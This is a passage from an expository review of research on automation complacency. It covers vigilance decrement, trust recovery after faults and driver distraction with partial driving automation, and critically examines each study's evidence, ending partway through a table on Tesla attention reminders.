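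The clicks did not show whether students had taken in the evidence they opened. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the evidence, but the other five had opened all of it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, including three who said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar memory gaps.

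Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The clerk does it if she opens a scan that shows 1,700, glances at the figure and approves 7,100, though a log of opened scans would record a proper check.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar missed blips more often the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he had people watch a clock-like display for occasional small irregularities in the hand's movement. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

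This is close to the 20 minutes that complacency took to appear in the gauge experiment. If the experiment had tested only people with unchanging automation, the faults they missed could have come from either tiredness or reliance on the software. But people with changing automation worked just as long and found more of the faults, so time on task alone can't explain the difference.

How far vigilance falls depends on the task. Loeb and Binford found that stronger signals made people both more accurate and steadier over time. They and others showed that people do worse when they have more events to inspect each minute, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. The evidence on complicated tasks is contradictory. Jerison gave people three displays to watch at once and found their performance fell from the first signal onwards. Adams and his colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources,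 in some cases for several hours, and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Elliott, an early critic, objected that close simulations of radar and sonar search never produced the steep early drop that Mackworth's clock did.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. A person can miss a signal because she can't tell it from the background, or because she noticed something but wasn't sure enough to report it. In signal detection theory, the first reflects her sensitivity and the second her criterion, which is the amount of evidence she wants before she says yes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression a signal makes and the average a non-signal makes, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions.

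False alarms help to distinguish a stricter criterion for saying yes from lower sensitivity. If people become more reluctant to say yes, they report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. If only their sensitivity falls, they confuse signals with non-signals more often. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of experiments (2025), raises a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. They then report nothing, which looks in the data much like a mix of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

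The criterion matters here because it can change through learning. According to the chapter on vigilance, people in many experiments became more reluctant to report signals, perhaps because they had discovered how rare the signals were. Such learning is an effect of exposure, and the clerk would show it if six months of correct amounts led her to assume that an odd-looking figure was probably right. Some of what researchers measure as fatigue may therefore be learned reliance.

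Mackworth's results suggest a way to distinguish fatigue from learned reliance. He found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging them to pay attention had no effect. Rest helps a tired person, but it does not undo the trust she has built up over weeks of seeing the software be right. If checking recovers after a break, fatigue is the likelier cause, but if it stays low, the person has probably learned to rely on the machine. Practice can also work against the decrement. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, the opposite of a fall in sensitivity within a watch.

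### Two hours at a radar screen

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people came to depend more on an aid over one long session. They randomly assigned 40 students to watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours, with or without help from software. The main danger was a conflict, in which two aircraft on the same path approached each other at the same altitude. To spot one, a person had to keep comparing the numbers beside the aircraft. The software raised an alert for all but two conflicts, missing one about a quarter of an hour into the session and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes.

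| Average time to notice | First missed conflict | Second missed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Without the software | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Students with the software were much slower only at the first missed conflict. By the second, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The researchers had expected these students to fall further behind as the session went on.

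The gap closed mainly because the students without software became almost ten seconds slower. Their average for all such events, dangerous or not, also rose, from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. The students with software became only about two seconds faster, which is little evidence that the first failure had put them on their guard, as it did participants in the life-support experiment.

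All 40 students noticed the first of these conflicts. 5 of the 20 with software and 4 of the 20 without it missed the second, so detection fell by about the same amount in both groups over the two hours. Both groups also reported similar increases in tiredness and boredom. The students were still looking at the screen, since they noticed three Xs replacing an aircraft's altitude as quickly at the end as at the beginning. They had more trouble with signals that required them to compare numbers.

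Two hours of automation did not make these students miss failures, although 20 minutes did in the gauge experiment. The difference may be that the students had no separate flying task to compete with the monitoring. Their result agrees with the gauge experiment when people had only the gauges to watch. It may also have mattered that the researchers told the students that acting as a backup to the software was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone remarked that their students usually took such tasks very seriously and often seemed to regard themselves as controllers of real traffic.

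They did not claim to have shown that controllers would stay alert over years of working with a system that almost never failed. They wrote that finding this out might take lengthy field studies with planted errors.

### Forty minutes in an automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

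A follow-up by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University varied how hard it was to watch for hazards. Rice announced the study in *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Sixty licensed drivers travelled through fog at 60 miles an hour and passed a stopped vehicle at a junction every two or four seconds. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out into the driver's lane by 38 centimetres. The automation could not detect these vehicles, so the drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second.

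Drivers' detection rate was highest in the first ten minutes, fell in the second ten, and showed no further significant drop after that. They did worse when the vehicles came more often and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. This suggests that the watching overloaded them rather than bored them, because having more to do should have reduced boredom and improved detection.

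The experiment is good evidence that watching is hard, but much weaker evidence about reliance. The automation never dealt with a badly stopped vehicle, so drivers could not learn from repeated successes to leave such vehicles to the car. But they had just done a practice drive in which 10% of the vehicles were dangerous and the simulator gave them feedback on every response. In the main drive, the share fell to 5.33% and the feedback stopped. A sensible driver would gradually realise that dangerous vehicles had become rarer and press the button less readily. False alarms fell along with correct detections, which fits this explanation, but tired drivers whose attention wandered would produce much the same pattern.

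In several vigilance experiments, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in the test. So an experimenter who includes many automation failures in the practice round, to make sure everyone understands the task, may make participants more watchful than new employees would be.

### Tired people who checked more

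Thirty-two engineering students checked more after being up all night than they did in a daytime session, which suggests that complacency is not just a form of tiredness. They supervised the same simulated life-support system in two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half of them did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, three of them with an automated aid.

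At night the students felt much sleepier and were slower in a simple reaction test. Yet they looked at 97% of the evidence they needed to check the aid's diagnoses, against 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds over each decision instead of 19.6. The aid made its only mistake near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw this mistake by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 at night.

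The students probably knew they were in a poor state and took more care to make up for it. This extra care would explain why they rated the night session as more effortful and responded more slowly in a side task. They may instead have kept busy with checks to stay awake.

Evidently, people can be tired without skipping checks, but this result does not contradict the vigilance experiments. An alarm announced every fault in the life-support system, so the students never had to notice one unprompted. A tired person may check carefully when prompted and still miss a faint blip on a quiet screen. A sleepless night is also hard to overlook, whereas the clerk may hardly notice that she is a little less alert at four in the afternoon than she was at nine.

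In the daytime session, the seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 75.5% of the evidence on average, compared with 94.9% for the nine who rejected it. Only the seven had checked less and less as the blocks went by. For the wrong diagnosis itself, they opened 61.5% of the evidence, while the nine opened all of it.

Across all 32 students, checking did not change significantly from block to block. A flat average can therefore hide a few people whose checking is already changing, as it might have in the earlier life-support experiment. The comparison involves only 16 people, whom the researchers grouped afterward by whether they made the mistake, but it is still a good reason to plot each person's checking separately before concluding that nothing has changed.

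### Failures per hour

The experiments differ enormously in how often people had to catch something that the automation had missed or could not detect:

| Task | Failures or hazards for the person to catch |
|---|---|
| Automated car, more frequent vehicles | 96 an hour |
| Automated car, less frequent vehicles | 48 an hour |
| Gauges, less reliable software | 42 an hour |
| Gauges, more reliable software | 12 an hour |
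| Radar screen | 2 in two hours |
| Life support, 20 correct diagnoses, no early failure | 1 in two hours |
| Life support, day and night sessions | 1 in four hours with the aid |

Experimenters who plant frequent failures can measure each person's detection rate and track how it changes from one ten-minute block to the next, which allowed Parasuraman's group to date the onset of complacency closely. Planting one failure per person is closer to ordinary use, but researchers then learn only whether that person caught it, and they need many people to estimate a rate.

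Single-session experiments can find causes that are hard to isolate at work. In the gauge experiment, everyone had the same amount of practice and the same other tasks, and the pattern of reliability changed how many faults people found. In the life-support experiment, the students who met an early failure were chosen at random, so their extra care afterwards was probably not because they were more careful to begin with. An office manager who noticed that the clerks with the most software errors also checked the most could not be sure whether the errors had made them careful or whether they found more errors because they were already careful.

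A laboratory can't easily give participants an error-free run as long as the clerk's. At ten faults an hour, a student in the life-support experiment would need 440 hours, or 220 two-hour sessions, to see 4,400 correct diagnoses.

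## Repeated sessions over days and weeks

Laboratories are unlikely to bring a student back 220 times, and most of the experiments below brought people back only two to seven times, so they add little exposure. But repeated sessions do help researchers separate the effects of tiredness from those of familiarity. Researchers can also introduce a failure between days when the automation works faultlessly and measure how much of its effect remains the next day.

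Few studies of automated driving have brought people back for repeated sessions. Frison, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Where We Come from and Where We Are Going*, reviewed 161 papers on automated driving published between 2010 and 2018 in three journals and three conference series. In 152 of them (94%), people took part in a single session. Of the other nine, five covered a short period, such as a week, and three looked at long-term effects, in some cases by survey. The review does not classify the ninth. The reviewers excluded systems that control only speed or only steering, so the count misses repeated-use studies of adaptive cruise control.

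### Faults that fade over several trials

Much of what researchers know about how trust recovers after a fault goes back to experiments with Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four of these experiments. In one, some faults were brief and others continued. Both kinds affected trust over several trials, and operators did not lose all their trust at once or recover it immediately.

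The time-series model that Lee and Moray fitted to such ratings reproduces this pattern. A simplified version is

Tₙ = φ·Tₙ₋₁ + a·Pₙ − b·Fₙ + eₙ

Tₙ is trust on trial n, Pₙ is how well the plant performs, Fₙ is the size of any fault, and eₙ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. Suppose that φ is 0.6 and that a fault lowers trust by 10 points on the trial where it occurs. Trust is 6 points below its usual level on the next trial, then 3.6, and less than 1 point below by the fifth trial after the fault. If the fault continues, the total loss grows from 10 points to 16, then 19.6, and approaches 25.

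With these numbers, trust also settles quickly when nothing goes wrong. After ten faultless trials at steady performance, it has moved more than 99% of the way from its starting level to its final level. A model of this form predicts a plateau, so someone who fitted it to the clerk's trust would expect the level in her sixth month to be about the same as in her second week. But the model has no term for slow drift, so it can't show that drift is absent.

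The model also measures exposure in trials rather than days. If the clerk takes a two-week holiday, n doesn't change, so the model predicts that her trust when she returns will be the same as when she left. Only repeated sessions can test whether this is true of people.

In another of the four experiments, operators' choice between manual and automatic control corresponded to trust combined with self-confidence, rather than to trust alone. A larger time-series model that included both attitudes and a constant for each operator's own preference accounted for at least 60% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Part of that fit must come from the constants, which only reflect that some people prefer manual control.

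Changes in self-confidence complicate any study that lasts for days. Participants who practise manual control get better at it, and may use the automation less because they trust themselves more. In an office, self-confidence could fall instead. If a clerk who no longer types in amounts comes to doubt that she would read a messy invoice better than the software does, she may rely on the software more even though her opinion of it hasn't improved.

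Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, also found that disturbances led operators to switch to manual control far more readily than to automatic. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance impaired their ability to run the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic, despite having good reason to, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically.

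### Three sessions and one failure to find

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied automation that hardly ever fails. This is closer to the clerk's position than the pasteurisation plant was, where operators had faults to notice and react to. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

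Realistic levels of reliability made people much worse at monitoring, and their monitoring declined further as they gained experience with the system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, reports this continuing decline for highly reliable systems in particular. People also monitored less well on displays that took more mental effort to check, and their monitoring of those displays also worsened with experience.

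Bailey's results are the most direct laboratory evidence that complacency can grow from one session to the next. The life-support students kept checking almost everything, but an alarm prompted each check, whereas Bailey's participants had to keep monitoring without prompts.

Lack of practice can't explain the decline, since practice should have made both the flying and the monitoring easier. But as participants learned to fly smoothly, they may also have learned which displays they could ignore without consequence, which is how learned carelessness works.

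Boredom is harder to exclude. Participants were occupied with flying an aircraft, but repeating the same flight is more boring by the third session. If boredom were the whole explanation, people whose automation failed often should also have gotten worse over the three sessions, and everyone should have flown less accurately. A decline only among people with reliable automation would point instead to what they had learned about the automation.

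Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that trust reduces monitoring. People trusted more reliable automation more, and monitoring fell as trust rose. In the dissertation, people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall. But cause and effect could run in either direction, because a person who misses a failure has no reason to trust the automation less. Two people who start with the same trust can end up with very different levels of it because only one happened to be looking when the automation failed.

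The effect of demanding displays fits the rule in the clerk's example, that people give up difficult checks sooner than easy ones, but simple overload would explain it just as well. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the consequences of a missed failure more serious. People who weigh effort against consequences should then return to checking the difficult displays, while overloaded people would be unable to.

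### Trust in cars from one day to the next

Researchers who have followed people through several days of automated driving disagree about whether trust rises.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched films of real traffic twice a day for three days, as if commuting in a fully automated car. Coloured shapes marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the software had recognised, and icons above pedestrians showed its prediction of whether they would cross. The software, an ordinary computer-vision system, made ordinary errors, such as labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian. Trust and the feeling of safety still rose over the three days, and were higher in the evening sessions than in the morning ones.

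Participants trusted the car more after seeing those errors repeatedly. Perhaps they concluded that the errors were harmless, since the car always got through in the films. They may also just have grown used to the display. They had nothing to operate or check, so the result concerns only how they felt about the car.

Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five consecutive days of automated driving. However, participants' awareness of the traffic around them varied with the driving situation and with how absorbed they were in other activities, such as using a phone. This suggests that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measures of attention.

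Two simulator studies published in *Human Factors* in 2026 suggest how some of this disagreement could arise. In these studies, 45 people supervised partial driving automation in city traffic on five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. Their trust rose during the drives and declined between them.

When trust rises during each drive and falls between drives, the measured trend depends on when the researcher hands out the questionnaire. Suppose trust rises by 6 points in each of five drives and falls by 6 before the next one. A researcher who asks only after each drive will report that trust is stable. One who asks before the first drive and after the last will report a rise of 6 points, and may attribute it to all five drives although a single drive produced it. If trust falls by only 4 points between drives, there is a real upward trend of 2 points per drive.

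People kept their eyes off the road about 20% of the time throughout, even as their trust rose and fell. The life-support students' attitudes also shifted while their checking stayed steady. Frison and colleagues warn that what users say about automation frequently doesn't match what they do. The trust studies they reviewed used more than twice as many questionnaire measures as behavioural ones. L3Pilot's *L3 L4 long term study about user experiences* (2021), from a European project on automated driving, handles repeated use more carefully by separately examining how people's side activities change, how well they take over, and when they switch the system on and off.

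A constant 20% doesn't show whether the drivers were watching well, because they could have looked away at harmless moments on the first drive and at riskier ones on the fifth. The five drives were spread over nearly two weeks but totaled only 125 minutes, about as long as the radar experiment, so they don't show what happens after 50 or 500 hours.

On the final drive the automation failed without warning. Of the participants who had encountered the system's limits on earlier drives, 65% intervened only after the car had passed a speed sign, compared with 86% of those who had not. If the 45 participants were split into groups of 23 and 22, these percentages correspond to 15 and 19 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. The difference is in the direction one would expect from the life-support experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

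The researchers suspected that participants expected something to happen in the last session. If so, they were probably more alert than usual, yet most still responded late. Drivers on an ordinary trip might respond even later. The expectation could also have narrowed the gap between the groups by making participants who had received no earlier warning from the car more alert.

### A wrong recommendation on the fourth day

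*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on how a single failure affects trust when there is a night between uses. In it, 171 people used PLANT, a system that made recommendations and presented material in a form matched to each person's learning style, such as bullet points or a spoken summary. For 89 people, all the recommendations were correct. The other 82 got a faulty recommendation in the fourth of seven interactions and correct ones in the rest. About half of the participants could also read an explanation of how the system worked, and anyone in that half who got the faulty recommendation was also told what had gone wrong.

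These are the average trust scores around the fault:

| | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, with explanation | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanation | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault on day 4, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Trust fell by 10.5 points among people who experienced the fault and had an explanation, and by 8.9 points among those who experienced it without one. It changed by about a point in the groups without a fault. These comparison groups provide much better evidence that the fault reduced trust than a before-and-after measurement alone would, because everyone had used the system for the same number of days and any weariness with it should have affected all the groups.

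By day 5, people with an explanation had returned to their starting level of trust, while people without one had regained a little under half of the trust they had lost. This does not establish that explanations repair trust, because the two groups differed by only 5 points by then, and the standard errors of their averages were 2.3 and 2.6. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 points in favour of no explanation to 12 points in favour of having one.

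Some of PLANT's users forgave a poor recommendation overnight, whereas the life-support students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. A poor recommendation from a learning aid matters less than a wrong diagnosis on a spacecraft, even a simulated one. The students also had no overnight break after the fault. If some of the lost trust comes from annoyance, it may return as the annoyance fades, and counting correct outputs since the fault would then misrepresent how trust recovers.

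### What people forget between sessions

In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues set out to measure what happens to trust while people are not using automation. They were thinking of shared automated cars, which someone might take from the airport to a hotel and not use again until the trip back. Participants used a driving simulator twice, a week apart, for about 45 minutes each time. After a tutorial, they supervised four drives of about seven minutes, each with ten junctions. The car stopped smoothly at most junctions, but braked late and hard at 8 of the 40 in each session. Participants could stop the car themselves if they felt its driving was unreliable.

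The analysis excluded 13 of the 38 participants, eight because of simulator glitches. The remaining 25 filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after the tutorial, after every drive, and again when they returned a week later. Seventeen gained trust in the first session, and 12 of those had lost some of it by the time they returned. Seven lost trust in the first session, and six of those had regained some. The correlation between the change in trust during the first session and the change over the following week was −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.23). Hunter and colleagues concluded that people forget part of the trust or distrust they have acquired and move back towards their initial level of trust.

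The conclusion may be right, but this correlation is poor evidence for it because both changes are calculated from the same rating. Participants gave ratings after the tutorial (R₁), at the end of the session (R₂) and a week later (R₃), so the two changes are R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. If a participant happens to give a slightly high rating at R₂, both her rise during the session and her fall over the next week will look larger.

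If nobody's trust had changed and each person's three ratings differed only by random errors with variance σ², the two successive changes in rating would each have a variance of 2σ², and their covariance would be −σ². Their correlation would then be −σ²/2σ², or −0.5, which is well inside the interval that Hunter and colleagues report. Random errors would also make the second rating the highest or lowest of the three for two-thirds of people, or about 17 of the 25. The researchers counted 18 people whose ratings reversed direction.

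Real changes probably did occur, since participants had experienced eight hard stops. To the extent that people kept those changes over the week, the correlation from noise alone would be weaker than −0.5, and forgetting could explain more of the observed −0.57. An easy way to check would be to have participants fill in two versions of the questionnaire at the end of the first session, then use one to calculate the change before the gap and the other to calculate the change after it. A chance error in one version would then affect only one of the two calculations.

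Answers to individual questions are more mixed. Changes in how suspicious people were of the car reversed most strongly, with a correlation of about −0.8, and all seven people whose suspicion had changed drastically in the first session moved back towards their starting point. Changes in how deceptive people thought the car was hardly reversed (−0.09). After the gap, 92% found the car at least as deceptive as before. The researchers take this as a sign that such impressions last, but the figure includes everyone who gave the same answer twice, and 80% were also at least as confident in the car as before. With 12 questions and 25 people, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

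The up-and-down pattern in the *Human Factors* studies is better evidence that trust fades between sessions. Random errors cancel out in an average over many people, so they can't make a group's average trust rise during each drive and fall before the next. The pattern doesn't show whether people forgot something or had merely been in a good mood at the end of a smooth drive. In the second case, the lower rating at the start of the next session would be more accurate.

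Longer gaps have had less effect. Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which people rated their trust after a drive in a simulator and again eight weeks later, just before riding in a real automated car. Average trust had not changed significantly. The automation had worked perfectly, so these people had no bad experience to get over. Their feelings about the real car, which was a different vehicle, could also have masked any loss of trust over the eight weeks.

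Hunter and colleagues proposed that people who have gained trust lose some and people who have lost trust regain some. An unchanged average would not contradict this, because the two changes can cancel out. If a dozen people each fall by 5 points and another dozen each rise by 5, the average stays the same. To detect the effect, a researcher has to follow individuals and look separately at those who had gained trust and those who had lost it.

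Many studies can't isolate the effect of the gaps between their sessions. In an earlier simulator experiment with adaptive cruise control, Beggiato and Krems had people drive the same route three times, with 7 to 24 days between drives. They measured trust before the first drive and after each of the three. As Hunter and colleagues point out, a change in trust from one drive to the next could therefore come from the gap, the drive or both. Another questionnaire at the start of each return visit would have separated the two effects.

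All this concerns trust, but the clerk's employer would care more about whether she opens the scans. After a two-week holiday, she might check more for a few days because the screens feel unfamiliar, or check less because she has a backlog of 400 invoices.

### Events against hours

One appealing reading of these experiments is that people adapt to events, and that the time between events matters little. Trust among PLANT's users barely changed over days of correct recommendations, then fell about ten points in a single drop. The pasteurisation operators reacted to faults over several trials and then settled. Drivers who had experienced the system's limits did somewhat better when the automation failed. If reliance generally works this way, researchers can study the effects of a year's worth of events in an afternoon.

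These studies cover too few hours of use to allow a fair comparison between the effect of those hours and the effect of a fault. A small group observed for five days can reveal a sudden drop of ten points, but not a slow change that ends up just as large. Among people who used PLANT without a fault, average scores changed by less than a point between day 3 and day 5, while each average had a standard error of 1.9 to 2.8 points. A steady change of a tenth of a point a day would be too small to detect in such data, but over the clerk's first 110 working days it would add up to 11 points, slightly more than the drop caused by the fault.

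Bailey and Scerbo's results also suggest that monitoring can change between events. Their participants' monitoring got worse as they gained experience with automation that almost always worked, probably because no conspicuous incidents occurred.

People who use automation for longer also encounter more events, such as errors. If the clerk's software gets one amount in 1,000 wrong, she can expect an error about every 25 working days, or roughly nine a year. In any given week, about four clerks in five would encounter none. A colleague who has used the software for twice as long can expect to have encountered about twice as many errors. If he then checks more or less carefully, an office manager who looks only at length of service will attribute the change to hours of use, though the errors may have caused it.

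Explaining changes in reliance by events could become impossible to refute. Over several months there will always be an update, a near miss or a story from a colleague, so a researcher looking for the cause of a change in behaviour will find a candidate close to the right date. To test the explanation, she would have to write down in advance which occurrences count as events and whether each should increase or decrease reliance. The direction is not obvious. In Lee and Moray's work, trouble with manual control should have led operators to use the automation, but mostly did not.

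The life-support experiment had the right structure for such a test. In a version repeated over weeks, some people would experience a failure in the first few days and others would not. Half of each group would then receive a deliberately wrong output after one week, and the other half after eight. People who had seen no failure should miss the wrong output equally often at both points if only events such as failures matter, but more often after eight weeks if error-free use gradually reduces checking.

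## Drivers over weeks and months on the road

Researchers can't deliberately make automation give a wrong output on a public motorway, because an error at 65 miles an hour might kill someone. They have to wait for the automation to reach its limits by itself, which may never happen during the study. But studies of real driving probably produce the densest long-term record of reliance anywhere. Nobody films clerks, for example, to see which scans they read. In the car, cameras film the driver's face and hands on every trip, while the car logs its speed, its position and which systems are on. An hour of video sampled once a second gives 3,600 observations of one person.

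Most of the road studies concern either adaptive cruise control or *partial driving automation*, also called Level 2, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems, and at the time of the studies below, both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A driver who took both hands off the wheel was therefore not meeting a stated requirement, even if the car was steering well.

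### Trust after the first few drives

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers through ten drives with adaptive cruise control over about two months. The drivers first read the owner's manual. Their learning, acceptance and trust all followed the power law. All three levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, when the drivers had covered 185 kilometres in three and a half hours, and none declined afterwards.

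As in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, the drivers tended to forget limits of the automation that they never encountered, and Beggiato and colleagues recommended reminding users of these periodically. Drivers' trust can therefore stay level while they forget some of the knowledge it should be based on.

A first drive can also lower trust, if people begin by expecting too much. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) studied 106 employees of the Dutch roads ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a country road and city streets. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their taking over, and did so before the drive, straight after it and two weeks later. The table gives five of the situations and an average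 calculated from all 12.

| Situation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Average of all 12 situations | 3.29 | 3.10 | 3.02 |

People came to trust the cars more in situations the cars could handle and less in several they could not. The cars occasionally strayed out of their lane in tight curves. Most drivers experienced this, and average trust in curves fell by 0.8 points. The average over all 12 situations fell by only 0.2, so a single general question about trust might have missed most of what these drivers learned.

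None of the drivers had encountered a deer, however. The event opened with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside each driver and explained the car, so people may have learned about deer from what they heard rather than from driving. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. The study had no comparison group that heard the talk without getting in the cars, so its results support a guided first drive but don't show what a buyer learns alone.

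### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. After about 90 minutes of training, the drivers used the car as they would their own. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten drivers. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses those ten as group A and adds groups B and C.

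Analysts coded only the video of motorway driving above 25 miles an hour, second by second. They counted a driver as distracted if she was doing something that occupied her eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, pressing buttons on the car's screen, eating or combing her hair. They separately recorded whether both hands were off the wheel.

The trial compared weeks 1 and 2 with weeks 3 and 4, using the odds ratio as its main measure. The odds of being distracted are the share of time a driver is distracted divided by the share when she is not, so a ratio of 2 means these odds doubled. The minutes per driver in the table are each group's total minutes divided by its number of drivers.

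| With Pilot Assist on | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per driver, weeks 1–2 | 10 | 14 | 120 |
| Minutes per driver, weeks 3–4 | 6 | 4 | 53 |
| Time distracted, first to second half | 5.7% to 18.8% | 7.4% to 24.7% | 31.8% to 33.7% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 3.28 (0.96 to 11.2) | 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.21) |
| Time with both hands off, first to second half | 0.5% to 6.2% | 0.1% to 0.0% | 1.5% to 2.0% |
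| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 9.55 (2.73 to 33.4) | too rare to estimate | 1.16 (0.26 to 5.14) |

Groups A and B were distracted more than three times as much in the second half as in the first, but the intervals are very wide, and group A's just includes no change. The intervals are wide because the data cover so little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in the second half and drove hands-off for 6.2% of that time, which is less than four minutes, in roughly 20 episodes. In group B, the increase came almost entirely from eating, grooming and similar activities, which occupied about nine minutes of video, so a few long meals could account for much of it.

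IIHS publicised a figure from this trial that needs correcting. According to a note added to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) after analysts had recoded the video, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 results, the ratio for that increase is the 9.55 in the table. The ratio that matches IIHS's figure, 17.4 (3.44 to 87.9), compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during weeks 3 and 4.

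Group C's drivers, by contrast, were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, and this did not change significantly. They became more distracted in manual driving, with an odds ratio of 1.53 (1.26 to 1.86), so the gap in distraction between automated and manual driving narrowed over the month.

Several things had changed by the time group C took part. The training for groups A and B emphasized the limits of the automation, while group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Group C's drivers also had to cover at least 100 miles of motorway a week. Volvo had updated the software twice, first to keep the automated steering on in more places and then to make the warnings more urgent. With nine or ten people in a group, nobody can tell which of these changes mattered.

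However, exposure may explain much of this difference. Drivers in groups A and B had about 17 minutes each with Pilot Assist in the coded footage over the whole month, less than participants get in many laboratory sessions. Group C's drivers had two hours each in the first two weeks alone. If people adapt during their first hour of use, groups A and B would still have been adapting in week 3, while group C would have finished early in the trial, and a two-week average would hide the change. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), likewise suggests that long exposure to roads where the system works well may have made group C adapt sooner.

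Researchers could test this with the existing footage by comparing each driver's first 15 minutes of Pilot Assist, whenever those minutes occurred, instead of everyone's first fortnight. If group C's drivers were already heavily distracted in their first 15 minutes, exposure would not explain the difference, and the training or the software would look more important.

### Learning how long the car will wait

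Many Level 2 cars issue attention reminders when a driver seems to have stopped supervising. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders over a month with a Tesla Model 3.

The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel to detect whether the driver's hands were on it. If it sensed none, a blue light flashed silently on the central screen beside a request to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, heard a tone, then more tones. Finally, the car slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip, which is called a lockout.

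| Week | Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

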